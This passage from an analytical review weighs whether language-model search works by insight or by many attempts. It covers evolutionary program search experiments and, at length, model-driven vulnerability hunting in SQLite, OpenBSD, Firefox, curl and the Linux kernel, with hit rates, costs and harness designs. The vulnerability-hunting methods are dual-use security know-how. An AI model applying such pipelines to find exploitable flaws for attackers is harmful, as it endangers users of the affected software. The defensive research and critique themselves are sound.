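They read this as evidence that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. That has not been shown, but it would count against brute force if it were. For example, if half the replays of a prompt matched the breakthrough, the random draw would have contributed only one bit of luck, and the model and the prompt would have supplied the rest.

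The figure of 0.76 refers to the whole score, not the improvement. If the parent scored 0.75 and the breakthrough 1.00, a replay that scored 0.76 would recover 4% of the improvement, but if the parent scored 0.20, the same replay would recover 70%. On the second autocorrelation inequality, replays reached 0.96 of the original score, yet the researchers label the pattern "parent-revert", which suggests that the replays only fell back to the parent's level. Two of the four examples they list have "neutral" and "regress" in their names, so some of the 36 events may not have been improvements.

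The median also implies that luck played some part. For at least half of the prompts, half or more of the replays scored no higher than about 0.76 of the original. Ten replays are too few to show how rare the original result was, since a result with a 1% chance of occurring would fail to reappear in ten attempts about 90% of the time.

A successful replay also does not separate the model's contribution from the loop's, because the prompt contains what the search had already found. *EvoReplay*, the software Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues provide for these experiments, includes a version of the test that leaves the run's history out of the prompt. If the score fell without the history, the loop's earlier work must have mattered. Their published results do not include that comparison.

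### Tuning one program from the middle of a run

Pelleriti and colleagues' other experiment asks how much of a run's progress could have come from adjusting numbers. They treat a program as a structure s with a list of adjustable numbers θ. If f is the score, the best that tuning can achieve without changing the structure is the maximum of f(s(θ)) over all values of θ. The tuning gap is what remains:

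tuning gap = best score in the run − max f(s(θ))

A large gap for the starting program would mean that the run had found a better structure.

The researchers tuned 36 programs from the middle of runs. A language model chose up to eight numbers in each program and proposed a range for each number. The researchers then used 24 evaluations of Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the scores so far to predict which values are worth trying next, to look for better settings. Tuning improved the scores of 22 of the 36 programs. The researchers also compared the tuned scores of 15 programs with the best score from the entire run, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, a Heilbronn run had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

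This is EvoTrace's best evidence for the deflationary reading. In most of the 15 cases, an optimiser with no information about geometry or programming could match everything the language model achieved in the later part of the run, using 24 trials that adjusted a few numbers. In those cases, whatever information the model had about the problem by then did not lead to better results.

But the model had already changed the programs used in the experiment, so the result includes the structural work of the early rounds and does not measure the gap for the starting program. The final programs did not receive the same 24 evaluations, and tuning might have improved them too. Some of the gain may also have come from more computing, because tuning could change how often a program restarts its search, up to ten times the original value. The evaluator's time limit would have restricted this, though.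 Pelleriti and colleagues do not explain why they compared only 15 of the 36 programs with the final best.

### Models that improve what they are given

If most progress comes from small changes, a good proposer should make small changes well. A team at Grenoble Alpes University tested this in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, using 15 models and eight tasks. The tasks were to find short routes through 30 or 60 cities, write prompts for summarising and simplifying text, fit formulas to data and write rules for bin packing. Each model ran twice on each task, for 30 rounds per run, with the same starting candidates and selection rule as the other models.

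The researchers first measured how well each model did without feedback, taking the best of 12 answers. This explained about 10% of the variation in final results. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model ranked seventh on first attempts but first after evolution, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. How often a run set a new best score explained about 20%, though this is partly circular because a run that keeps setting new bests tends to finish higher. Together, the two measures explained 25%. Novelty, measured as the distance from a candidate to the most similar earlier one, explained almost none of the variation.

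Successful models were local refiners, whose proposals often improved on the parents in the prompt while staying fairly close to them. The team tested this directly by having a weaker refiner with similar first-attempt ability write some of the proposals. On the 60-city routes and one of the bin-packing tasks, results worsened steadily as the weaker model's share grew. On summarisation prompts the effect was smaller and less consistent. The two models in each pair may have differed in other ways, but this test is better evidence than the correlations.

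The learned prior can contribute a lot even when a search proceeds by local refinement. A model that often finds an improving change is selective in Newell and Simon's sense, even if each change is small. Local refinement is less compatible with insight as restructuring, but most of these tasks did not allow restructuring. A candidate route is a list of cities, and rearranging the list cannot introduce a new way of describing the problem. The finding about novelty may therefore not extend to searches over whole programs. It also may not extend to models newer than those in the study, which date from 2023 to 2025.

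### Whether rare edits carry the discovery

EvoTrace makes it plausible that most edits are minor and that numerical tuning could replace many of the later ones. A defender of insight can reply that the discovery lies in a few structural edits and that tuning only refines it. A new algorithm often starts with badly chosen constants and may score below a well-tuned old one. Later edits to those constants raise the score and appear in the record as the improvements, although they would have been useless without the new algorithm. This could explain why architectural changes are not prominent among the edits that set new best scores.

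The reply is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it on these runs. A direct test would remove a structural edit from the final program, tune both versions with the same budget and compare them. Pelleriti and colleagues say their software supports experiments that remove components, but they report no results from any.

Even if structural edits proved decisive, many would not be insights. Importing a standard library can greatly improve a program's score, but it takes little more than knowing that the library exists. The label "architectural change" covers both textbook methods and unprecedented ideas, so someone who knows the field still has to read the code to tell them apart.

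EvoTrace's runs were also much shorter than those of AlphaEvolve and FunSearch. If a decisive edit appeared once in 10,000 proposals, EvoTrace's 121 runs would together contain about one on average.

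## Field results: language models hunting for software vulnerabilities

Software engineers have for years tested important programs by fuzzing, a search method that uses almost no knowledge of the problem. Vulnerability hunting therefore offers a comparison with brute force that most of the mathematical studies lack. Many flaws also have a clear test of success, because an input either makes the program misuse memory or it doesn't.

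### How fuzzing searches

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. To test an image viewer, it might repeatedly change some of the bytes in a few valid pictures and open the results. Most of the altered files cause nothing worse than an error message, but occasionally one makes the viewer write outside the memory reserved for the picture, a mistake that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a machine. The viewer may keep running after such a mistake, so engineers usually add a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory.

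Random changes alone would rarely get far into a complicated program, so most modern fuzzers use coverage guidance. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as giving priority to inputs that explore new code paths. An input that reaches new code goes back into the pool for further mutation, much as a good program goes into a hybrid's archive. The fuzzer records which code an input reached, but it has no information about what that code is for.

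Some checks give little or no partial credit of this kind. Suppose the viewer continues reading a file only if it contains a particular four-byte number, and it compares all four bytes at once. A file with three correct bytes then gets no further than a file with none, and there are about 4.3 billion possible numbers. Anyone who reads the source code can copy the number, which saves 32 bits of search. Those bits come from the code, and training supplies only the ability to read it. Engineers can reduce this advantage by giving the fuzzer a dictionary of likely values, but a dictionary does not help much when several conditions have to hold together.

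Tests can also reach a line of code without checking it thoroughly. Anthropic describes a flaw that earlier tests missed even though they had reached the affected code five million times.

### Starting from a suspicion

In a model-guided hunt, the model first reads part of a program's code and identifies a possible flaw in a particular place. It then writes a test for it and runs the program. Depending on the result, it drops the hypothesis, revises it or reports a flaw. The evaluator is often the same sanitizer that a fuzzer would use, but the model tries far fewer inputs.

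Big Sleep, a project of Google DeepMind and Google's security team Project Zero, had an early success with this approach. The Big Sleep team reported that the system had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024). The flaw had not yet reached an official release, and SQLite's developers fixed it on the day they received the report.

The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code, gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain unfixed. This method, called variant analysis, is based on the theory that a known bug probably has a similar one nearby.

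In the successful run, the model's first test failed because it relied on a component missing from that build of SQLite. The model looked for a built-in substitute and wrote another test. Its suspicion was still vague, and the new test caused a crash by exposing a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. The discovery was partly lucky, but the model then explained the cause correctly and wrote a short test that triggered the flaw on purpose. One of the SQLite developers' internal checks also helped by catching the error.

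The researchers then asked why fuzzing had not found the flaw first. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, tested a build of SQLite without the relevant component. Another fuzzing setup used an older version of the code that did not have the flaw. Years of routine fuzzing therefore provide almost no evidence of how hard this flaw was to find.

For a better comparison, the researchers ran AFL, a coverage-guided fuzzer, on a build that did include the component. AFL did not find the flaw in 150 CPU-hours. They also tried adding the necessary keywords to its dictionary, and concluded that AFL could find the flaw quickly only if it started from an input very close to one that triggers it.

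This is some evidence that the model's reading of the code saved a lot of search, but 150 CPU-hours is only about three hours on a server with 48 processor cores. AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, because most random changes make a query invalid. Google Project Zero thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. It also did not say how many code changes the model had examined without success, so we can't compare Big Sleep's search budget with AFL's 150 CPU-hours.

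### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities without needing a known bug to start from. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple loop. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and, in a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model was free to read the code, run the program and add debugging tools. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, and the files the model had rated most likely to contain interesting bugs came first. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

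About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing library, cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws in addition to a 16-year-old one.

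The thousand runs were spread over different files, so one success does not imply that the model had only a one-in-a-thousand chance, or about ten bits of sampling, of noticing the flaw when it read the right file. If a thousand files were each read once and only one contained the flaw, a model that always noticed it would still have succeeded only once. The runs would then resemble a systematic scan, with each file receiving a competent reading. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many runs each file received, and only repeated runs on the flawed code could show whether the model finds the flaw reliably or found it by luck.

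One comparison kept the number of runs fixed. Several models each got one run on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where test data enters a program, and each run's worst crash was graded on five levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each produced around 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two mildest levels, a handful at the next two, and ten at the fifth level, which means complete control over what the program does next.

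For mild crashes, Mythos Preview's advantage is only a little over one bit. Neither of the older models succeeded at the top level, so the advantage there could be much larger. More runs cannot explain the advantage, although Mythos Preview may have done more work within each run. Anthropic says these abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than specific training in attacks.

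Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can't find a previously unknown flaw by remembering it. As with the mathematical records, this rules out a stored answer, but the model may still be using a familiar idea. It may recognise a known type of mistake in unfamiliar code, as security experts do.

Outsiders could check very little of what Anthropic reported in April 2026. Developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so Anthropic withheld most of the details and published digital fingerprints of its reports, which will later prove that the reports existed at the time. Its claim to have found thousands of serious flaws rests on 198 reports that hired experts reviewed. The experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model on 89% of them. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings for review first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

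### Firefox and curl

Firefox offers a better check because its developers had to fix what the model found. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. An earlier collaboration using Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148.

Mozilla's follow-up, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, these included 41 that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found through its own work. Only about a third of the 111 came from methods such as fuzzing and manual inspection, and most of the others came from language models.

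The increase also reflects a larger effort. More than 100 people contributed code to the April fixes, and Mozilla had built its own harness on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had produced too many false alarms to be practical. Those models only read the code, while the new harness lets a model write and run tests, so suspicions that the tests don't confirm can be discarded. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better harness, but its figures do not show how much each contributed.

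Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases a high rating on symptoms such as misused memory, whether or not anyone has shown how to attack Firefox with the flaw. An attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to do serious damage.

Mozilla adds that it has seen no flaw that "couldn’t have been found by an elite human researcher." Elite researchers find what fuzzers miss largely by reasoning through source code, so a model that finds the same flaws may be doing something similar. But it may also find them in another way, and it is easier to say that an expert could have found a flaw once someone has pointed it out. Some of these flaws had survived for 15 or 20 years. If an expert could have found each one, people probably lacked the time to read so much code so carefully, and the model did that reading cheaply. Its search would then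 consist of many moderately insightful readings, which is neither a single flash of insight nor brute force.

The harness's logs also offer a rare record of failed attacks. Mozilla saw many attempts to escape Firefox's protective sandbox by a route that human researchers had used before. These failed because Mozilla had since closed that route with a change to the browser's design. The model was evidently trying a known type of attack, but the logs do not show how often it tried anything new.

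Results were much less dramatic for curl, a tool and library that billions of devices use to transfer data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was offered access to Mythos Preview but instead received a report from a scan someone else had run. According to his post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's security team accepted one, at low severity. Six months later, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, reported 45. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts on these in another post, *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

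| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos Preview, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or simply wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Total reported | 5 | 45 |

In November, 41 of the 45 reports correctly identified bugs, but only five identified vulnerabilities, so the false-alarm rate depends on which is counted. The scanner supplied a test with each finding, but such a test can show that a program misbehaves without showing that the misbehaviour affects security. Stenberg notes that curl had recently raised its threshold for a vulnerability, which lowered the share it accepted. One report proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about.

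The figures for Firefox and curl are not comparable. Firefox is a far larger program, Mozilla's team worked on it for months, and a flaw only had to misuse memory to get a high rating. Curl had one scan in May, after other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in under a year. Stenberg concluded that Mythos Preview might be slightly better than those tools, and that the excitement about it was mainly marketing. But he considers AI tools in general much better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

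The May scan found little, but his later figures suggest that there was more to find. Within weeks, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and by November it had confirmed 81 that year. Some may have been in newer code, but the single scan probably missed many of them.

### Joining models to fuzzers

Some systems combine a language model's suspicions about where flaws lie with fuzzing, which mutates test inputs. In FuzzingBrain V2, language models divide a program by feature, read one function at a time and list suspicious points. A verifier model discards the points it is certain are wrong. For each remaining point, a model writes code that generates test inputs. If these fail to trigger the suspected flaw, a fuzzer mutates them while the model prepares its next attempt.

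Sheng and colleagues tested FuzzingBrain V2 on 40 flaws from the 2025 final of AIxCC, a competition for automated security systems organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. It found 36, while the winning team in the competition had found 29. However, FuzzingBrain V2 had an advantage, because the researchers told it which fuzzer and sanitizer to use for each flaw, while the competitors had to try all the combinations. Claude Code, a general programming agent, found 26 with the same information and up to two hours of human guidance per flaw.

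The models raised 1,277 suspicions, and the verifier passed 96 of them, including 35 of the 36 flaws the system eventually found. The verifier wrongly rejected the other flaw. However, the system also turns rejected suspicions into starting inputs for a general fuzzer that runs in the background, and the fuzzer found the flaw from these inputs.

Ablations give a better idea of what each part contributes:

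| Version of FuzzingBrain V2 | Flaws found, of 40 | Hard flaws found, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 36 | 9 |
| Without the general background fuzzer | 35 | 8 |
| Without the verifier | 30 | not stated |
| Without tools that show what happens when an input runs | 28 | 1 |
| Without the fuzzer aimed at the model's suspicions | 19 | 0 |

The background fuzzer was the first to reach 21 of the 36 flaws, but the system reached only one fewer flaw without it, so the slower model-guided route could reach nearly all of them too. On the hard flaws, the system nearly always failed if the model could read the code but could not see what its inputs had done. Sheng and colleagues did not test blind search. Every version used a language model, and even the background fuzzer started from inputs that a model had written.

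One hard flaw took the model 127 rounds. It could reach the vulnerable code only with certain unusual values, and most values of the right kind failed an earlier check. Once a tool showed that its inputs were not getting through, the model found a value that worked by trial and error. Its understanding of the code kept the list of candidates short.

The test cost $1,786 in total, and more than half of that was spent on the four flaws that FuzzingBrain V2 never found. Researchers can measure this on a benchmark because they know the flaws are there. When a search of real software finds nothing, the program may have no flaws or the search may have missed them, and published accounts rarely include such cases.

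Sheng and colleagues' field results show how unreliable these counts can be. Their abstract reports 29 previously unknown flaws in 12 projects, all confirmed and fixed, but the body of the paper reports 41 in 19 projects, with 26 confirmed and 23 fixed.

*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) presents AFuzz, a system that drops most of the mutation used in traditional fuzzing. AFuzz starts from the report of an old bug. A model works out the underlying mistake, suggests other places where the same mistake could occur, and tests each suggestion. In about a month on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, AFuzz found 40 bugs, including three duplicates. Four of the bugs earned rewards totalling $35,000. The budget covered only about 750 of the 3,146 old bugs collected, so AFuzz found about one new bug for every 20 old bugs it started from.

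AFuzz provides some of the best field evidence of transfer. Starting from a bug that Big Sleep had found in one of V8's compilers, it found the same kind of mistake in a different compiler, where the code looked quite different and the input that triggered the bug was in another programming language. A fuzzer that mutated the old input would almost certainly have missed it. Old bugs from V8 also led AFuzz to 18 distinct bugs in two other JavaScript engines. The idea in each case came from a known bug, but the model had to recognise the mistake in a new form.

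AFuzz divides its work among four specialised agents and records which suspected vulnerabilities it has already examined at each place in the code. Evolutionary program search could use a similar record, because its models often restore lines they had deleted. Dividing the work may matter less than keeping the record, since a single agent that organised its own work did about as well as the four. This is consistent with the finding that simple loops often perform as well as elaborate ones in mathematics.

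### Hard to find, or never looked for

The age of a flaw is a poor measure of how hard it is to find, because age also depends on how thoroughly people have searched. The SQLite flaw was in a component that the usual fuzzing left out. Sheng and colleagues report a similar case in a text-processing library, where the existing fuzzing setup tested the standard version of a function but never reached a variant that contained the flaw. FuzzingBrain V2 wrote a new setup for the variant and confirmed the flaw within 12 minutes. Choosing to look there took some judgement about the code, but ordinary fuzzing might have found the flaw just as quickly if someone had aimed it at the variant.

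Other cases are harder to explain this way. FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, and Mozilla lists a serious Firefox flaw in code that its own staff and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively. In both programs, the models found what a great deal of near-blind search had missed. In curl, however, Mythos Preview found no problems in the most heavily tested parts.

The researchers' choice of targets affects the results too. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws, which are easy to verify and familiar to their team. Mozilla uses human judgement and automated signals to direct its models to particular files and functions. We can't infer from a high success rate on such targets how the same models would do on flaws that cause no crash, or in code nobody thought worth scanning.

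A new kind of tool also tends to find the most bugs when it is first used. Google Project Zero says that AFL was very effective at finding bugs in SQLite in 2015, but that after years of use it seems to have reached a natural saturation point. Language models may now be in a similar early period, and Stenberg expects any project that has not yet used them to find a huge number of flaws once it does. curl, which has used them heavily, was still receiving more than one report a day in the spring of 2026. Almost none were serious, and the project had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

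## Replications: model, harness or number of attempts

Anthropic produced its Mythos Preview findings with a new model, a harness that let it run and test code, and a large number of runs. Any of the three could explain the results. A better model has a higher chance p of noticing a flaw when it reads the right code, and a larger number of attempts n gives it more chances to do so. A harness can choose what the model reads, specify what it should look for or discard its mistakes. Outsiders have repeated parts of the work with other models and software to try to find out which of the three matters most.

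### A hundred runs of one prompt

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025), Sean Heelan measured p for a single flaw a year before Mythos Preview. He had found the flaw by hand in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code and wanted to know whether OpenAI's o3 would find it too. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, enough to identify the flaw, along with a short description of the component and the type of flaw to look for. The only harness was a script that sent the same prompt 100 times.

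o3 reported the flaw in 8 runs, said there was no bug in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28. (The figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off or some runs count twice.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none. Two equally good models would differ by as much as 8 and 3 about one time in five, but 8 against 0 is hard to put down to luck, so the model made a difference with everything else fixed.

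Heelan then supplied about 12,000 lines of code, and o3 found the flaw in 1 of 100 runs. In another run, o3 reported a similar flaw that he had not known about, so counting only the runs that find one known flaw can understate what a search finds.

The number of runs that gives a 90% chance of at least one hit is

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. With p = 0.08 this is 28 runs, and with p = 0.01 it is 230. Supplying nearly four times as much code therefore made the search about eight times as long, a loss of three bits. The estimates are rough, because eight hits in 100 would also fit a true rate of 4% or 15%, which would require 57 runs or 15.

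Someone who made the 28 runs could expect about two correct reports and eight false alarms. For the larger amount of code, Heelan puts the ratio of correct to false reports at about 1 to 50, so 230 runs would produce two correct reports and more than a hundred false alarms. An expert who spent half an hour on each report would need over 50 hours to check them all.

Sampling costs far less than the expert's time. Stanislav Fort's *System Over Model* gives the price of GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, as $2.50 per million input tokens. At that rate, having a model read the larger body of code 230 times would cost about $58, plus the cost of the model's output. Heelan admits that with so many false alarms he might not have read every report carefully.

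He also says that it doesn't matter if 99% of the answers are nonsense, as long as there is a way to verify them. A harness that automatically tests each suspected flaw can therefore make a search practical without making the model any better at detecting flaws.

### Showing the model where to look

Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. The system uses models from several developers, so AISLE benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. Fort draws this conclusion in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* from tests he published in April 2026.

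He took a flaw that Anthropic had showcased, a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system. He isolated the function that contained it and explained where the function's data came from, then asked eight small or inexpensive models to assess the code in a single reply, without tools. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters (the internal numbers set in training) for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

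The models did much worse on the subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, although Fort hinted in the prompt at what to consider. One of the eight models produced a full explanation of the flaw and another produced a partial one, while a third labelled the code robust.

A reader then pointed out that the smallest model also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran six of the models three times on each version. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18. A warning was thus only 1.5 times as likely for the faulty version as for the repaired one, which makes it worth about 0.6 bits of evidence. The smallest model flagged both versions every time, so its warnings could not distinguish them. Repaired code is an especially hard case because it looks so much like the original, but understanding an argument includes recognising when it no longer applies,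 as with the chessboard whose colours balance but which dominoes still cannot cover.

The main objection is that isolating the function removes most of the search. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, compares this to pulling the needle out of the haystack beforehand. FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 source files, so picking the right one at random would take about 15 bits of luck, and finding the right function within it would take more. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan.

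### AISLE's reply

Fort argues in *System Over Model* that a cheap model can search all the code, so it doesn't need to work out where to look. He built a simple scanner that gives each file to a model separately. The model writes a briefing on what the file does, looks for flaws, and then reviews its findings several times. It can search the code for particular words but cannot run anything.

Fort ran six models three times each on the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and on the repaired file they correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs. The smallest model, which had flagged the repaired function every time in the earlier test, did not falsely report the flaw in any run. This is good evidence that a harness can correct a model's errors, although Fort counted only false reports of this flaw, not other false alarms in the same file.

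He then scanned the entire kernel with GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. With help from coding assistants, Fort examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team was still investigating a more serious finding that had been in the code for about 26 years. All of this, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, cost less than $100 in model fees.

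The scan partly answers the objection, because it found these bugs by searching the whole kernel. For the showcased flaw, though, Fort tested only the file that contained it. He argues that the result would be the same in any directory, since the scanner reads each file independently. That is true of the model's reading of the file, but someone would still have had to pick the flaw out of hundreds of other findings. Reading every file moves much of the difficulty from searching to checking, since a scanner that wrongly flags just 1% of 35,000 files produces 350 false alarms.

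In *System Over Model, Tested*, the pseudonymous researcher clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the vulnerable one, using two models that anyone can download and run on a single consumer graphics card. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the scanner accepted 30 findings, one of which was a real defect, though not the showcased one. GPT-OSS-20B detected the showcased flaw, but its repeated reviews gave conflicting results and the scanner dropped it.

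These misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further runs on the vulnerable file, and GPT-OSS-20B upheld it on review in 11 of 14 further attempts. The false alarms were more persistent, so clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model checks whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. The added stage cut Gemma's findings from 30 to five and GPT-OSS-20B's from 21 to four. In a separate test, it kept the showcased flaw all five times.

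Here the harness changed while the model stayed the same. But clearbluejar, who sells a course on building such systems, designed the new stage after reading the false alarms it later removed, so the stage still needs to be tested on different code. It is also unclear whether the five remaining findings included the one real defect.

### Whole files with a simple prompt

Semgrep tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the same two flaws that Fort had used. Its prompt essentially asked them to find the vulnerability in the file. Each model had eight attempts with the whole file and eight with only the relevant function.

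When the models had the whole file, they named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 40 runs on the FreeBSD flaw and 1 of 40 on the OpenBSD flaw. When they had only the function, the FreeBSD figure rose to between 31 and 35 of 40, a range given because Semgrep's text and tables disagree about one model, DeepSeek R1. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each gave a complete account once in eight attempts.

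This supports the objection that isolating the code makes the task much easier. But part of the improvement is automatic, because a model that sees only one function can't flag a different one. Semgrep also did not test repaired code, so some of these successes may have come from models that would have flagged any code.

The poor results on whole files have other possible explanations. Qwen 3.6 Plus mentioned the right function in all eight runs on the OpenBSD file, but in seven of them it put another problem first. A search that followed up several suspicions per file might have counted those as successes. Eight runs are also very few, since a model with o3's 8% hit rate would find nothing in that many about half the time. Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview, so its results cannot show that Mythos Preview would have done better with the same prompt and number of runs.

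Results for one model, GPT-5.4, allow a rough comparison of the two companies' methods. It found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs with Fort's scanner, but in only two of eight with Semgrep's simple prompt. If the two setups were equally good, chance would produce a split this favorable to Fort's about 6% of the time. The companies also used different scoring rules, so the result is only weak evidence that the harness matters.

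### Crediting the harness

In an August 2026 post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, the security researcher Niels Provos argues that the ability to find such flaws comes from the harness as well as from the most advanced models. He used IronCurtain, an open-source harness that he maintains. In it, one model directs the investigation and assigns tasks to others, and a shared journal records what they have tried.

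Provos used it to look for the old OpenBSD flaw, which he had introduced in 1998. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but did not produce a working test. He then switched to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and confirmed the flaw with some manual steering. Because he had chosen the code and knew the answer, this shows that an older model could recognise and confirm the flaw, but not that the model would have found the flaw unaided.

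Provos's later runs are better evidence. After he improved the harness, it found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used projects. For one of these runs, he replaced Anthropic's models with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). That run found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library. An investigation cost about $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet. The cost with GLM 5.1 was similar to Sonnet's, although GLM 5.1 used nearly three times as many tokens.

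These runs show that finding old, unreported flaws does not require Mythos Preview. They give less reason to credit the harness, because Provos did not run the same models on the same code without it. He also ran GLM 5.1 on a different target from the Anthropic models, so we can't compare their results directly. He does not report how many false alarms the harness produced, and he has withheld the names of the projects until their developers fix the flaws. He says model quality still matters, and a smaller model he tried could not run the workflow at all.

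### Changing the harness

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) kept each model fixed and changed the instructions and information the harness supplied. They scanned about 150 files of a real product whose flaws were not public at the time. The minimal prompt was only a request to review the code for vulnerabilities. A more detailed prompt listed 27 categories of flaw and explained how to avoid false alarms. A third version added a map of how the program's functions call one another.

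The table gives the average number of confirmed flaws over two runs. Each percentage is the share of reports that later checks rejected or could not confirm.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 (10.0%) | 86.5 (6.5%) | 80.0 (5.3%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18.4%) | 91.5 (11.2%) | 87.0 (18.3%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13.3%) | 71.5 (28.4%) | 42.0 (29.4%) |
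| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 (32.3%) | 21.0 (20.8%) | 25.5 (32.9%) |

Going from the minimal prompt to the detailed one more than doubled GLM-5.1's total but raised GPT-5.5's by only 8%. Much of what the detailed prompt explained may not have been new to GPT-5.5. Adding the map to the detailed prompt helped only Gemma, and the other three models found fewer flaws with it. Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that results varied a great deal between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

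GLM-5.1 improved with the detailed prompt, but an average run cost $71, compared with $13 with the minimal prompt. The cost of one detailed-prompt run would have paid for five minimal-prompt runs, and nobody knows how many flaws those five would have found together. The detailed prompt may have made GLM-5.1 better at noticing flaws, or it may have made the model work longer, which is closer to making more attempts.

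There are limits to what a harness can do for a weak model. *MetaVul* (2026) used software to search for better harnesses with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, then tested those harnesses with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. With one of them, GPT-4o told faulty functions from their repaired versions better than with the other methods compared. But it classified both functions correctly in only 103 of 435 pairs, slightly fewer than expected from tossing a coin for each function.

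### Changing the model and the number of passes

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, keeping the harness fixed while varying the model and the number of passes. All of them worked for AISLE or had ties to it. The test set was 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had found in eight projects. Ten inexpensive models each made four passes over the files containing the flaws, using a version of Fort's scanner.

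In AISLE's own data, changing the model made much more difference than either of two changes to the harness. Over four passes, the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws and the worst found 38. Giving the models a briefing on the code raised the total across all ten from 493 to 514 successes out of a possible 950, and adding more rounds of review raised another total from 974 to 1,007. But every model had the basic harness, so the test doesn't show how they would do without it.

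Extra passes helped, but less than the average hit rate would suggest. With the briefing, the average model found about 35 flaws in one pass and 51 in four. If every flaw had the same 37% chance of being found on each pass, four passes would have found about 80. Some flaws were therefore easy for a given model and others nearly impossible, much like the Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra solved either in nearly every attempt or in none. The formula for 90% success works for one flaw with a known hit rate, but using an average rate overstates the benefit of repeated passes. All ten models missed the same eleven flaws in all four passes.

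Switching models was a slightly better use of extra passes than rerunning the strongest one. One pass by each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four passes by the strongest. Twelve passes split between three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while the strongest model's four passes cost $128. A different model has a different learned prior, so it may well find flaws that another model would miss in any number of passes.

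AISLE has reported several critical flaws in FreeBSD that Mythos Preview had missed, and Fort cites such findings as evidence for his company's system. But this comparison favors whichever system searches second, because it counts only what the first search missed. A fair test would also have to count what Mythos Preview finds after AISLE has finished.

### The missing experiment

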